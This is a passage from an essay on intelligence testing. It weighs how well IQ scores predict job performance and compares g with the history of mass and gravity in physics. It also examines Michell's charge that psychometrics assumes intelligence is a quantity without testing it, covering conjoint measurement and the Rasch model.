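Evidence from both sides of the dispute gives a hiring manager a better estimate, about 0.4 for medium-complexity jobs in the older studies. Sackett and a co-author found in 1994 that the spread of scores among applicants for a particular job is about 10 percent narrower than in the workforce as a whole, and Ones and Viswesvaran accept that finding. When Salgado and Moscoso repeated Hunter's calculation from the original technical reports, they got a ratio of 0.77 for medium-complexity jobs instead of 0.67. Together, these findings give a U of about 0.90/0.77, or 1.17, and the formula then raises 0.36 to 0.41. With a U of 1.1, which Sackett and colleagues regard as about the most one can normally expect, the result is 0.39.

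More recent studies give lower correlations. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) combines 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people. The average correlation was 0.16, or 0.22 after corrections that included one for range restriction in the studies that tested applicants. *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates* (Steel and Fariborzi, 2024) compares 649 correlations from four periods. At the extremes, ability accounted for 42.3 percent of the variation in performance in the older data (a correlation of about 0.65) and 2.6 percent in the recent data (about 0.16).

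Steel and Fariborzi attribute the low estimates to the spread of education. Employers now use degrees as a stand-in for ability, so the applicants for any one job are more alike in ability than they used to be, and test scores predict less well among them. This would answer an objection from Cucina and Hayes, who point out that jobs have become more complex and that scores predict best in complex jobs, so the correlation should have risen. Ones and Viswesvaran, discussing an earlier set of post-2000 studies that gave a correlation of 0.24, suspect that once the tests' value seemed settled, researchers mainly published contrary results or studies promoting rival methods. Nobody has yet ruled that out, and Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, still argue for using the tests in hiring and admissions.

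| Estimate for job performance | Correlation | Higher scorer performs better |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 reanalysis of Hunter's data, medium-complexity jobs, as reported by Salgado and Moscoso | 0.62 | 71% |
| Schmidt and Hunter, medium-complexity jobs | 0.51 | 67% |
| Sackett and colleagues, all jobs, mostly older studies | 0.31 | 60% |
| *A Contemporary Look*, studies from this century | 0.22 | 57% |
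| The same recent studies without corrections | 0.16 | 55% |

### Outcomes that resemble tests

Cucina and Hayes also reply that supervisors' opinions are a poor measure of performance. They reanalysed some of Hunter's 1983 figures without correcting for range restriction. Ability correlated at 0.27 with supervisors' ratings, but at 0.49 with hands-on tests, in which workers carry out tasks from the job. On this view the old figure of 0.51 was about right, and supervisors' ratings understate how well ability predicts performance.

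A sceptic will notice that the correlation was higher when the outcome was itself a test. Critics of testing have long suspected that scores predict success because schools and employers reward the same things as the tests, such as working fast on unfamiliar problems and following instructions exactly. If they are right, part of the prediction is built in before anyone collects data. Test makers build in more when they choose tasks that predict well, as the publisher of the WAIS-5 did.

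Some of the evidence fits. In the English study, g predicted mathematics far better than art. In Salgado and Moscoso's data on medium-complexity jobs, the uncorrected correlations of intelligence scores were 0.31 with tests of sample tasks, 0.27 with supervisors' ratings and 0.21 with records of what the workers produced. The first and last figures come from small samples, of 562 and 357 people, but the correlations don't support the idea that scores predict best where work is measured most objectively.

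Other results are harder to explain this way. The GATB employers never saw the scores, so they can't have been rewarding them directly, although they may have valued the same habits. Cucina and Hayes cite a sample of 14,892 people in which reasoning tests predicted how accurately people fired a handgun at a stationary target, a skill hardly any school teaches, with a corrected correlation of 0.27. Scores on the Scottish test of 1947 also predicted death, which was a surprise because its writers did not choose the questions to forecast heart disease at seventy.

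A critic can still argue that social institutions produce the effect, because high scorers stay longer at school and get safer jobs. Calvin and colleagues note that many working-class members of the 1936 generation started out in mines, shipyards and factories, which may partly explain why respiratory disease shows the strongest link. When they adjusted for smoking and adult social position in a second Scottish sample, the associations shrank by 16 to 58 percent.

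An instrumentalist doesn't have to win this argument, because an admissions officer can use a prediction that depends on how schools work as long as schools keep working that way. But the instrumentalist has to accept that the correlation partly reflects the institutions and may fall when they change.

### Background and effort

Scores might also predict outcomes because they reflect something else about a child, most obviously a comfortable home. Calvin and colleagues tested this on about 4,000 of the Scottish children, using data on the father's occupation, overcrowding at home and absence from school. Adjusting for all three weakened the links between scores and death by 7 to 26 percent. When they instead compared only children who had attended the same school, the links weakened by up to 30 percent, but this comparison may overcorrect because some schools selected able pupils.

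Three rough measures can't capture everything about a family, so the share of the association due to background is probably somewhat larger than these figures. It would have to be several times larger to explain the whole association.

Effort is harder to rule out as an explanation. A child who tries hard on a dull test may well grow up to revise for examinations, turn up for work and take prescribed medicine. Calvin and colleagues cite an earlier study of some of the same Scottish children, in which ratings of their dependability in adolescence also predicted when they died. Dependability did not account for the link between intelligence and death, which counts against effort as the main explanation. But a dependability rating is only a rough guide to how hard a child tried on one morning in 1947, and the finding does not show whether effort explains the links with examination results or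 jobs.

### What the instrumentalist may claim

The second premise of the instrumentalist argument, that scores predict outcomes people care about, is true. They predict school results strongly, but claims about how well they predict job performance are usually too strong. Deary (2005), in *Intelligence, health and death*, called the scores "unrivalled as predictors of job performance", citing Schmidt and Hunter. In the revised ranking of predictors by Sackett and colleagues, structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, come first.

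Even a modest correlation can be worth money to an employer. Schmidt and Hunter estimate the yearly gain from each person hired by multiplying three numbers: the correlation, the standard deviation of the value of workers' output, and the average score of those hired, in standard deviations above the average applicant. They put the standard deviation of output at 40 percent of salary or more, or at least $16,000 for a job that pays $40,000. If the firm hires the top-scoring half of its applicants, their average score is about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. Using the $16,000 figure, the gain per person over hiring at random is about $6,500 a year at a correlation of 0.51, $4,000 at 0.31 and $2,800 at 0.22. For a firm that hires a hundred people, even the smallest of these gains adds up to about $280,000 a year.

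Test scores predict an individual applicant's job performance even less precisely than they predict a pupil's grades. At a correlation of 0.31, job performance varies about 95 percent as widely among people with identical scores as it does among people in general.

Instrumentalists also have to say which population, decade and outcome each figure applies to. An astronomer can use one value for the mass of Jupiter to calculate the paths of all its moons, but the correlation between IQ and job performance depends on who applied, when they applied and who judged their work. If a concept's legitimacy depends on its usefulness, intelligence has become a less legitimate concept in hiring since the 1960s, perhaps only because more people went to university.

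Predictive power is also not specific to intelligence. *Reaction times match IQ for major causes of mortality* reports that people's reaction times to a simple signal predict death about as well as their IQ does. Predicting well does not make a reaction-time test or a structured interview the better measure of intelligence, just as it did not for the index that counted parents' education.

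## How physics used mass and gravity without explaining them

The third premise of the instrumentalist argument is that physicists used mass, gravity and temperature with great success before anyone could explain them. This is true of mass and gravity, and their full history supports the instrumentalist case better than the one-line comparisons psychologists usually offer.

Few of those comparisons are to mass. Towers (1988), in *Intelligence and g*, a newsletter article for members of the high-IQ society Mensa, gives the plainest version of the comparison with gravity. Towers argues that nobody can detect gravity directly, but people can measure its effects and use it without knowing its ultimate nature, and that the same is true of g. Jensen compared intelligence with electricity in 1969. In *Phlogiston, Animal Magnetism, and Intelligence* (1994), he likened factor analysis to the periodic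 table of the elements, though he warned readers not to carry the analogy much further. Eysenck compared intelligence with heat in a 1981 passage that the website *Differential Psychology Quote du Jour* reproduces. Carroll mentioned mass, but only in a list with gravity, distance and force. Akbay (2025), in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, reports that Richard Herrnstein, a prominent defender of IQ tests, cautioned people in 1973 who compared psychometrics with physics. Herrnstein thought the virtue of a science as young as psychology was a "pragmatic predictiveness" over a limited range of events.

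### Newton's circular definition

Isaac Newton began his *Mathematical Principles of Natural Philosophy* (1687), the founding work of classical mechanics, with a definition of mass. He called it the quantity of matter and said that it arises from a body's density and volume together, so air that is twice as dense and fills twice the space contains four times as much matter. The physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach objected in *The Science of Mechanics* (1883) that this definition is circular, because density is itself defined as mass per unit of volume.

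Newton's own examples suggest a way to compare quantities of a single material without any prior notion of mass. He mentions snow, dust and powders packed more tightly. If a child presses two jars of snow into one, that jar holds twice as much snow. Mach granted this for bodies of the same chemical make-up. But packing gives no rule for how much lead counts as the same quantity as a jar of snow. Biener and Smeenk's *Cotes' Queries* reports that Roger Cotes, who edited the second edition of the *Principia*, pointed out to Newton that the book relied on two conflicting conceptions of quantity of matter. Roughly, one was about the space that matter fills and the other about its resistance to force.

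Newton could still measure mass because he used weight rather than his definition. Mach illustrated the difference between weight and mass with a heavy flywheel on a well-balanced axle. The axle carries the wheel's weight, but it still takes a hard push to start or stop the wheel turning, because its mass resists the change. Scales respond only to the pull of gravity, so Newton needed evidence that this pull is always proportional to this resistance, whatever the body is made of.

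He got it from pendulums. Let $m_i$ be a bob's inertial mass, which is its resistance to acceleration, and $m_g$ its gravitational mass, which fixes how hard gravity pulls on it. If $L$ is the length of the pendulum and $s$ the local strength of gravity, the time for one full swing is

$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{\frac{m_i}{m_g}\cdot\frac{L}{s}}.$$

Newton compared pendulums with gold and wooden bobs. He made the bobs the same size, so that air slowed them equally, and hollowed them out until they weighed the same. If gravity pulled on gold one part in a thousand harder than on wood, relative to its inertia, each swing of the gold pendulum would take one part in two thousand less time, and after a thousand swings it would be half a swing ahead. The pendulums kept time with each other, and Newton reckoned that he could have detected a difference in gravity's pull of one part in a thousand.

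Mach compares weight with the pull of a strong magnet. The magnet pulls on many bodies quite repeatably, but nobody uses its pull to measure mass, because it accelerates different materials very unequally. Weight works as a measure of mass because gravity accelerates all bodies equally at a given place, which Newton checked. Repeatable readings alone are therefore not enough to show that an instrument measures what it is meant to measure.

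Mechanics succeeded even while its definition of mass was flawed. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used small irregularities in the motion of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet should be, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within about one degree of that position.

### Gravity without a cause

Newton said even less about what gravity is. He wrote in the *Principia* that he was giving only a mathematical account of forces, not their physical causes. Critics found this unsatisfying. He replied in the *General Scholium*, a closing essay added to the second edition in 1713, that he had not been able to discover the cause of gravity from the phenomena, and "I frame no hypothesis". For him it was enough that gravity "does really exist, and act according to laws" that account for the motions of the planets and the sea.

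Those words support the agnostic version of instrumentalism but not the fictionalist one, because Newton did not treat gravity as a mere calculating device. He was sure that it existed and suspended judgement only about its cause. He also kept wondering about that cause. He ended the essay by speculating that a "subtle Spirit" hidden in all bodies might explain gravity, as well as electricity, light and sensation, but he dropped the subject because he did not have enough experiments.

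The laws were also exact enough to rule out explanations. In the leading account at the time, Descartes held that a whirlpool of fluid around the Sun carried the planets along. Newton showed that the fluid would have to turn at two different rates at once. A planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, speeding up as it gets closer to the Sun. For a whirlpool to carry it that way, the time the fluid takes to circle the Sun would have to be proportional to the square of the distance. But from one planet to another, the period is proportional to the distance raised to the power 1.5. Jupiter is about 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so the first rule would give it a year of about 27 Earth years, while the second gives the correct value of about 12. Comets were another problem for the theory, because they travel in all directions straight through the supposed whirlpools.

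Newton's law of gravity included no mechanism, but it strictly limited what the mechanism could be. Newton could say that any cause of gravity had to reach the centre of the Sun and planets without weakening, act in proportion to the amount of matter rather than the surface area, and fall off with the square of the distance. The correlations among mental tests have limited explanations of g much less, and they fit every interpretation of it that Neisser and colleagues listed.

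### Mach's definition, step by step

Mach's repair makes no use of density, or of "quantity of matter" at all. He first proposed it in 1867, in a paper that, as Physics Today's *Ernst Mach on bodies and buckets* recounts, a journal rejected. The procedure goes like this:

1. Let two bodies, A and B, act on each other while nothing else interferes. Two carts on a smooth track with a compressed spring between them would do.
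2. Measure the acceleration of each. The accelerations always point in opposite directions, which Mach says only experience can teach.
3. If the accelerations are the same size, call the masses equal.
4. If they differ, take the masses to be in the inverse ratio of the accelerations:

$$\frac{m_A}{m_B} = \frac{a_B}{a_A}.$$

Suppose that a spring pushes two carts apart, and cart A accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and cart B at 6. Then A has 6/2 = 3 times the mass of B. If B is then paired with a third cart, C, and B accelerates at 4 and C at 2, C has twice the mass of B. These ratios can be used to predict what will happen when A and C are paired for the first time. If B's mass is one unit, A has three units and C has two, so C should accelerate one and a half times as much as A, whatever spring is between them. If C accelerates at 3, A should accelerate at 2.

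Mach stresses that two bodies could, logically, each match a third in mass without matching each other. He imagines three elastic beads on a frictionless ring. A and B behave as equal masses, and so do B and C, but C behaves towards A as if it were heavier. A hits B and passes on its speed, B passes it to C, and C then hits A, which moves off faster than it did at the start, while C keeps some speed too. Every lap would add energy from nowhere. We know from experience that masses are consistent, because nobody has ever seen this happen.

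Mach concluded that the concept of mass contains no theory, only a fact of experience, and that going further would lead to obscurity. This conclusion strongly supports instrumentalism, but Mach also held definitions to a standard that Boring's slogan, that intelligence is what the tests test, does not meet. Mach said that anyone may define the ratio of two masses as the ratio of their weights, but must then justify using that number in the law of action and reaction and everywhere else that mass occurs. By the same standard, a psychologist may adopt Boring's definition, but must then give some evidence that the number means something beyond the tests.

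Mach's definition of mass could also have failed. Some critics say g never ran that risk. In Cato Unbound (2007), the psychologist Eric Turkheimer compared g to longitude. On this view, giving the name g to the largest dimension of a set of tests is no more a discovery than choosing the Greenwich meridian was in 1884. This is right about g as a summary variable but a little unfair to Spearman, because his tetrad equation, like Mach's comparison with a third body, can turn out false. In the earlier example with four tests, the three products all came to 0.3024. If tests 1 and 2 are both verbal and correlate at 0.80 instead of 0.72, one product rises to 0.336 and the equation no longer holds. Real tests do cluster like this. Jensen's account puts several layers of narrower factors between the tests and g, so the surviving claim is more complicated than Spearman's original one.

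### What physicists have explained since

Mach was wrong about going further, because physicists did and learned a great deal. The discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012 gave them good evidence that elementary particles such as quarks and electrons get their mass through a field that fills all of space. This mechanism accounts for only about 1 percent of the mass of ordinary matter. A proton has a mass of about 938 million electronvolts, while the masses of its three quarks add up to about 9 million. Most of the rest is the energy of the moving quarks and of the field that binds them together, which counts as mass because energy and mass are equivalent.

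Nobody can derive the masses of the quarks or the electron from anything more fundamental, so physicists measure them and put the values into the theory. Nobody has fully explained why inertial and gravitational mass agree, either. Einstein made the agreement a principle of general relativity, his theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time. If bodies follow the shape of spacetime, it makes sense that they all fall alike, but the theory assumes from the start that they do.

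Physicists still test whether gravity pulls on all materials in proportion to their inertia. Touboul, Métris and colleagues (2022) give the final results of one such test in *MICROSCOPE mission*. A French satellite that orbited the Earth from 2016 to 2018 carried two hollow cylinders, one inside the other, made of a platinum alloy and a titanium alloy. As they fell around the Earth, electrical forces held them in place relative to each other. If gravity pulled harder on one metal relative to its inertia, the instrument would have had to push that cylinder back with a force that rose and fell as the satellite turned. A second pair, both of platinum, served as a control. After five months of free-fall data, the measured difference between the metals was −1.5 parts in 10¹⁵, with a statistical uncertainty of 2.3 and a systematic uncertainty of up to 1.5, so the team detected no difference. In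 a fall of 100 metres, a difference as large as those uncertainties would separate two objects by less than a hundredth of the width of an atom.

Touboul and colleagues had reason to think they might find a difference. Nobody knows how to turn general relativity into a consistent quantum theory, and several attempts to do so predict weak new forces that would make different materials fall slightly differently. Physicists are still studying why Newton's measurement works, more than three hundred years after his pendulum experiments.

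### An unexplained quantity and a quantity that explains nothing

For the instrumentalist, this history shows that scientists can measure a property long before they can define it satisfactorily, as Newton did with mass, and use it to make predictions long before they know its mechanism, as he did with gravity. Anyone who calls IQ scores worthless because psychologists cannot agree on a definition of intelligence, or because nobody has found g in the brain, has to explain why the same objection would not have discredited mechanics in 1700.

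But the instrumentalist's analogy leaves out that mass had a place in exact laws in 1700. An empty 50-kilogram cart pulled with a force of 100 newtons accelerates at 100/50 = 2 metres per second squared. Masses add, which is an empirical finding, so with 150 kilograms of bricks on board the same pull accelerates the cart at 100/200 = 0.5 metres per second squared. Mass therefore explains why the loaded cart is slower to start, even though Newton could not say what mass ultimately is. The same mass, measured by one weighing, can also be used to calculate the cart's weight on a bridge and the result of a collision with another cart.

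If we invented a quantity called sluggishness and said that a cart starts slowly because it is very sluggish, we would explain nothing, because the slow start is the only evidence of sluggishness. Mass would have the same problem if people could measure it only by watching the cart move, but weighing the cart the day before gives the same number as pushing it.

Whether g is more like mass or sluggishness as an explanation depends on what someone wants to explain. "She solves puzzles well because she has a high g" is nearly circular, like an appeal to sluggishness, if the evidence for her g is that she solves puzzles well. "She did well in her examinations because she has a high g" is a better explanation if she took the tests years before the examinations, as pupils did in the English study of GCSE results. But g has no law like the one that lets a physicist use mass to calculate how a particular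 cart will respond to a particular load. A psychologist can use g to predict only the average marks of a group, from a correlation that varies with the sample.

A science does not need exact laws, and most of medicine has none. Blood pressure predicts strokes only loosely, but it still helps explain them, because doctors know a good deal about how high pressure damages arteries, and patients have fewer strokes when drugs lower it. Psychologists who want g to explain in this looser way need the same kind of evidence, and predictive correlations are not enough.

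### Whether a definition has to come first

The political economist Blair Fix (2020) draws the opposite lesson from mass. In *Why 'General Intelligence' Doesn't Exist*, he argues that precise measurement follows from precise definition. In his account, Newton defined mass as force per unit of acceleration, m = F/a, and good measurement followed. Psychologists never defined intelligence precisely, so in Fix's view they have nothing definite to measure.

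The history is wrong, because Newton defined mass by density and volume and measured it by weight. He could not have defined it as m = F/a without circularity, since he measured a force by the motion it produces in a given time and defined the quantity of motion as velocity multiplied by mass. Mach avoided this circularity by defining mass without force, first in a rejected paper 180 years after the *Principia*. Fix himself concedes in a note that physicists use "mass" for both the resistance to acceleration and the source of gravitational pull. Measurements of the two agree, but the definitions don't require them to.

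Fix makes a better argument in the same essay. Physicists ignore a body's colour when they measure its mass because colour has no place in Newton's laws. Intelligence test makers leave out athletic, musical and social skills, and Fix thinks they do so because English speakers call a mathematician intelligent but a musician talented. If he is right, ordinary usage, rather than a theory like Newton's, determines what intelligence tests measure.

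Jensen partly answered this by starting from abilities instead of intelligence. He defined an ability as voluntary behaviour that people can repeat better than chance and that observers can judge by an objective standard. An ability counts as mental if differences in it owe little to sharp senses, strength or dexterity. He reported finding no two mental abilities that are consistently uncorrelated in a large, unrestricted sample of the population. This finding does not depend on the everyday meaning of "intelligence", and Spearman had found long before that even musical talent correlated with classics among schoolboys. But Jensen chose the boundary of mental ability himself, and he set aside some apparent exceptions because the tasks did not meet his criteria. Mechanics, by contrast, leaves out colour because colour does not affect how bodies move.

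Fix's objection would be much stronger if it were about laws instead of definitions. Physicists measured mass well long before anyone could define it without circularity, because one set of equations related the results of weighing, pushing and colliding objects.

### Precise concepts and broad ones

James Flynn, known for showing that IQ scores rose from one generation to the next, wrote a short commentary in the *Journal of Intelligence*, *Intelligence: Pre-Theory and Post-Theory* (2014). He argued that people who demand a precise definition of intelligence to guide research have the order backwards. A field starts with a broad concept that only shows researchers where to look. Astronomers started with the question of how heavenly bodies affect one another's movements, which left room for Descartes' whirlpools, Newton's attraction and Einstein's curved space. Precise concepts come later,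 and each belongs to a particular theory. Flynn warned against letting supporters of a successful theory use its precise concept to decide what the whole field may study.

Flynn thought that Newton's followers had made this mistake with gravitation and that Jensen made it with g. Jensen treated the rise in IQ scores as hollow because the gains did not correlate with g. Flynn thought that people really had become better at solving complex problems, and that cognitive skills unrelated to g also predict how students do at university. His own broad concept was "solving problems of cognitive complexity". In *Can We Define Intelligence* (Cambridge University Press, 2016), he added that such a concept puts all the tests in context, while narrower, measurable concepts make the predictions. An instrumentalist who judges every concept by its predictions would have no use for either the broad concept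 or the astronomers' question.

Flynn's complaint about g is more convincing than his history of physics. The Newtonians may have been intolerant, but their concept's precision also helped to overturn it. By the end of the nineteenth century, astronomers knew that the point of Mercury's orbit nearest the Sun was advancing about 43 seconds of arc per century (roughly an eightieth of a degree) more than Newton's law predicted. Einstein's theory accounted for the difference in 1915. A vaguer law would have accommodated the discrepancy. When a correlation between IQ scores and job performance is 0.22 instead of 0.51, researchers can attribute the difference to the sample, the supervisors or the decade. The theory of g predicts no exact figure, so neither result contradicts it.

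## Whether intelligence is a quantity in the way mass is

A two-kilogram weight and a three-kilogram weight in one pan of a balance exactly offset a five-kilogram weight in the other. This is a fact about weights, not just arithmetic. Volumes, for example, don't always add: half a litre of pure alcohol mixed with half a litre of water makes about 0.96 litres, because the molecules pack together more closely. Masses do add, at least for objects big enough to put on a balance, so the number 5 has a definite meaning: a five-kilogram object offsets five one-kilogram objects. The unit is the same in Oslo as in Lima, and converting it to pounds only takes multiplying by 2.205.

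IQ scores don't add the way masses do. Combining a person who scores 60 with one who scores 70 doesn't give 130 of anything. One IQ point is a fifteenth of the standard deviation in one age group, so its size depends on how much people in that group differ. A score of zero would mean about 6.7 standard deviations below average, not an absence of intelligence.

### Equal steps and mere order

On an IQ scale, the step from 100 to 115 looks as big as the step from 115 to 130. Test makers often get these equal steps by fitting percentiles to a bell curve, which they could do with almost anything. Suppose the person at the 50th percentile of income in a town earns $40,000, the person at the 84th earns $80,000 and the person at the 98th earns $160,000. Scored the same way, their "income quotients" would be about 100, 115 and 130, although the second step is twice as many dollars as the first. An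 economist could see the distortion because income is measured in dollars, but psychologists have no such unit for intelligence. The number of right answers can't serve as one, because it depends on how many easy and hard questions the test maker included.

In 1946 the American psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales into four types, according to how freely people can change the numbers without losing information:

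| Type | What the numbers convey | Changes that do no harm | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Which category something is in | Any relabelling that keeps categories distinct | Blood groups coded 1 to 4 |
| Ordinal | Order | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals, by which scratches which |
| Interval | Order and relative size of gaps | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | Calendar years |
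| Ratio | All of this, and ratios | Multiplying by a positive number | Mass |

James Flynn drew a different distinction, between absolute, quasi-absolute and relative scales, in *Measuring Two Different Things*, a 2007 reply to his critics published in Cato Unbound. Lengths and numbers of beans have absolute scales. A thermometer gives a quasi-absolute scale of climate, because a few degrees matter more to people near freezing than in mild weather. IQ scores and g are relative, since they only place people in "a pecking order". Flynn thought some tests still allowed rough absolute judgements. For example, a person with a vocabulary of 500 words can't read a serious novel today and couldn't have read one in 1900. An overall IQ score doesn't allow such a judgement, because a high score may come from a large vocabulary or from a knack for three-dimensional puzzles.

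Flynn's vocabulary example gives an absolute scale for the number of words a person knows, but not for verbal ability. Going from 500 words to 1,000 changes what a person can read far more than going from 20,000 to 20,500, and we can't tell from word counts how much more ability either step requires.

The type of scale affects conclusions that psychologists often draw, such as which of two groups has the higher average. Suppose the two people in group A score 90 and 130 on a test, and the two in group B both score 108. Group A has the higher average, at 110. If a psychologist re-expresses the 130 as 112 and leaves the other scores alone, everyone keeps the same rank, but group A's average drops to 101, below group B's.

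If the same numbers were body weights in kilograms, the order of the averages would be fixed. On a large balance, the two people in group A would outweigh the two in group B, 220 kilograms to 216. Writing 112 for the heaviest person would be a mistake that anyone could detect with a set of weights. If IQ scores convey only order, neither version of the scores is a mistake.

Some comparisons hold under any such stretching. If group C scores 100 and 115 and group D scores 95 and 110, C keeps the higher average however the scores are spaced, because each member of C outranks a counterpart in D. Likewise, if two large groups have scores that follow bell curves of the same width, the group with the higher average stays ahead. The order of the averages can reverse when one group's scores are more spread out than the other's, as group A's are.

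### Michell's charge

Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, has argued since 1990 that psychometricians assume the attributes they study are quantities and have never seriously checked. Michell (1997) explains that real numbers can express the ratios between levels of a quantity, as when one page is 1.4 times as long as another. The German mathematician Otto Hölder set out the conditions for this in 1901, three years before Spearman's paper on general intelligence.

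An attribute is ordered if, of any two different levels, one is greater, and if a exceeds c whenever a exceeds b and b exceeds c. To be a quantity, it must also have, whenever a exceeds b, some level c that makes up the difference exactly, so that a = b + c, and these sums must obey the rules of arithmetic. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, points out that many psychologists wrongly think every ordered attribute must be a quantity. Psychological theories sometimes explain why one question is harder than another, but none explains what would make a question require exactly twice as much ability.

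Michell blames Stevens for hiding the problem. Stevens defined measurement as "the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules", so assigning numerals by any rule counts as measurement. Psychometricians then reasoned that because they routinely multiply test scores and add constants to them, the scores must form an interval scale. This reasoning is backwards, since the structure of the attribute ought to determine which changes to the numbers are harmless.

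According to Michell, a science becomes pathological when its practitioners accept a hypothesis without seriously testing it and fail to notice that they have done so. He suggests that psychologists wanted the prestige of measurement and, after the Second World War, the research grants that went with it. Those motives may be real, but they have no bearing on whether intelligence is a quantity. Michell does not claim to know that it isn't. He says psychometrics would not be pathological if its practitioners openly treated this as an assumption that still needs testing.

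### A test that uses only order

Nobody can lay two abilities end to end like rulers, but Duncan Luce and John Tukey's 1964 theory of conjoint measurement offers another way to test for additive structure. It applies when two factors together produce a result. In some cases, the order of the results alone can show whether the factors have that structure.

Suppose a psychologist sorts people into three groups by ability, using only their rank, and gives them three questions. The table shows the percentage of each group that answers each question correctly.

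| | Hard question | Medium question | Easy question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low group | 20 | 35 | 60 |
| Middle group | 40 | 55 | 70 |
| High group | ? | 75 | 90 |

The middle group scores 40 percent on the hard question and the low group scores 35 percent on the medium one, so the step in ability from low to middle is larger than the step in difficulty from medium to hard. The high group scores 75 percent on the medium question and the middle group scores 70 percent on the easy one, so the step in ability from middle to high is larger than the step in difficulty from easy to medium. If ability and difficulty are quantities, and results depend on the difference between them, the two steps in ability together must be larger than the two steps in difficulty together. The high group must then score higher on the hard question than the 60 percent the low group scores on the easy one.

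If the missing figure turns out to be 50, the prediction fails. Every row and column of the table would still be in the right order, with more able groups doing better on every question, but no set of numbers for ability and difficulty could reproduce the results by subtraction. The table would violate a condition that measurement theorists call double cancellation.

Passing the test would support the hypothesis without proving it, because comparisons with more groups and questions set further conditions. Chance differences in a small sample could also produce a false failure or hide a real one. Michell reported in 2008 that researchers had worked out how to diagnose additivity only for double cancellation and the next condition, triple cancellation. He considered even these tests second best and thought compelling evidence would have to come from a psychological theory that predicted the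 results. In *The Mystery of Missing Psychometric Corpus* (2026), he argues that textbooks and courses still leave out logical criticism of the field, some of it from before 1950.

### What a good fit can establish

Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, answered an earlier version of Michell's charge. They conceded that the charge applies to classical test theory, whose "true score" exists by definition, and to the common practice of adding up right answers and treating the total as a measurement. They denied that it applies to item response theory, a family of models that relate each answer to a hidden ability.

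The simplest of these is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. If a person's ability is θ and the difficulty of a question is β, the probability of a right answer is

$$P = \frac{e^{\theta-\beta}}{1+e^{\theta-\beta}}.$$

In the Rasch model, a person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly. Someone one unit more able has a 73 percent chance, and someone two units more able has an 88 percent chance. Each extra unit multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7, for every person and every question. If the model is true, its unit therefore has a constant meaning, unlike the IQ point, and abilities lie on an interval scale. Borsboom and Mellenbergh describe the model as a version of conjoint measurement that allows for error.

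Researchers test item response models and often reject them. A poor fit may mean that ability is not a quantity, but it may also mean that the questions draw on several abilities or that the model's curve has the wrong shape. Borsboom and Mellenbergh reply that scientists never test a hypothesis in isolation. In *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, Michell answers that he was criticizing psychometricians, not models, and that what an experiment tests depends on what the experimenter already accepts.

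Michell has stronger objections to relying on a good fit. Test makers usually start with a large pool of questions and discard those that fit badly, so some of the fit comes from the selection. His subtler objection is that the information about distances between people comes from their distractions and slips. If psychologists could remove all of these, people would answer every question below their level correctly and every question above it wrongly, and the answers would show only who ranks above whom. Michell finds it paradoxical that better conditions would make the measurement worse, and he compares the quantitative scale to planets that an astronomer sees only through haze. The paradox is weaker if chance is part of how people think, because removing it would then change the ability instead of giving a clearer view of it.

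Even if the Rasch model fits the data perfectly, the data do not determine the spacing between abilities. Michell shows that the model works equally well if every θ is replaced by $e^{\theta}$, so that the chance of a right answer depends on the ratio of ability to difficulty instead of the difference between them. Suppose two people have abilities of 0 and 2.2 on the original scale, and two others both have 1.2. The second pair has the higher average, 1.2 against 1.1. On the new scale, the first pair's abilities become 1 and 9.0 and the second pair's both become 3.3, so the first pair has the higher average, 5.0 against 3.3. Both scales imply the same probability for every answer, so no test results could favour one scale over the other.

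Physicists could likewise replace every mass with its logarithm, but they have a good reason not to. The masses of ordinary objects add when the objects are combined, and the logarithms of those masses don't. Psychologists have no comparable operation that singles out one scale of ability.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh, who are realists, think that a property can be real and measurable even if its effects are not additive. They imagine a question that is harder than another for some very clever people, because it misleads them into looking for a complicated answer, but easier for everyone else. Such a question could still provide information about intelligence. They are right that a failed cancellation test would not show that intelligence is unreal or even that it is not a quantity. But this also means that the Rasch model, which gives the unit its constant meaning, is very unlikely to be exactly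 true, as they acknowledge.

A defender of IQ might also point out that temperatures do not add, since two buckets of water at 20 degrees make one bigger bucket at 20 degrees. Density behaves the same way. This refutes the view that all quantities must add when objects are combined, but Michell requires only that the differences between levels be additive. Physicists can show this for density by deriving it from mass and volume, whereas psychologists have no established quantities from which to derive intelligence.

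### Predictions that need only ranks

An instrumentalist can accept most of this and still use the tests. A university that admits the top 500 applicants needs only their order, and Michell himself notes that order is enough for many uses of tests. Forecasts don't depend on the spacing of scores. If pupils who score 130 get an average mark of 70 in mathematics, their average will still be 70 if someone relabels their score 112.

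The correlation coefficient depends on how scores are spaced along the scale, though not very much. Suppose IQ scores and grades both follow bell curves and correlate at 0.50. If a psychologist stretches the IQ scale so that each standard deviation doubles the score, the correlation falls to about 0.44. Every forecast stays the same, provided the forecaster uses a curve instead of a straight line.

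The American psychometrician Susan Embretson has defended the Rasch scale on practical grounds. Michell quotes her admission that for psychological attributes "there is no natural metric", and her argument that equal intervals on the scale still have the same meaning for the chance of solving questions. He objects that usefulness is never enough reason to accept an empirical claim as true. His objection is fair against a psychologist who says that intelligence really is a quantity, but not against one who only wants good forecasts.

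Even the order of people's total scores depends partly on the test maker's choices. Suppose Mia does better than Leo on vocabulary and Leo does better than Mia on spatial puzzles. Who gets the higher total depends on how the test maker weights the two. If one person does better than another on every part, the order is clear, and the positive manifold makes such cases more common. In other cases, the total puts people in an order that their separate results don't establish.

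### Measurement and price

Jana Uher, a psychologist at the University of Greenwich, argues in *Statistics is not measurement* (2025) that measurement must meet two conditions. Investigators must be able to trace a result back to the property they are measuring and to nothing else, and other people must be able to understand how much of that property the number stands for. A shopkeeper who weighs apples meets both conditions, because the apples press on the scale and the kilogram refers to a standard that every country shares.

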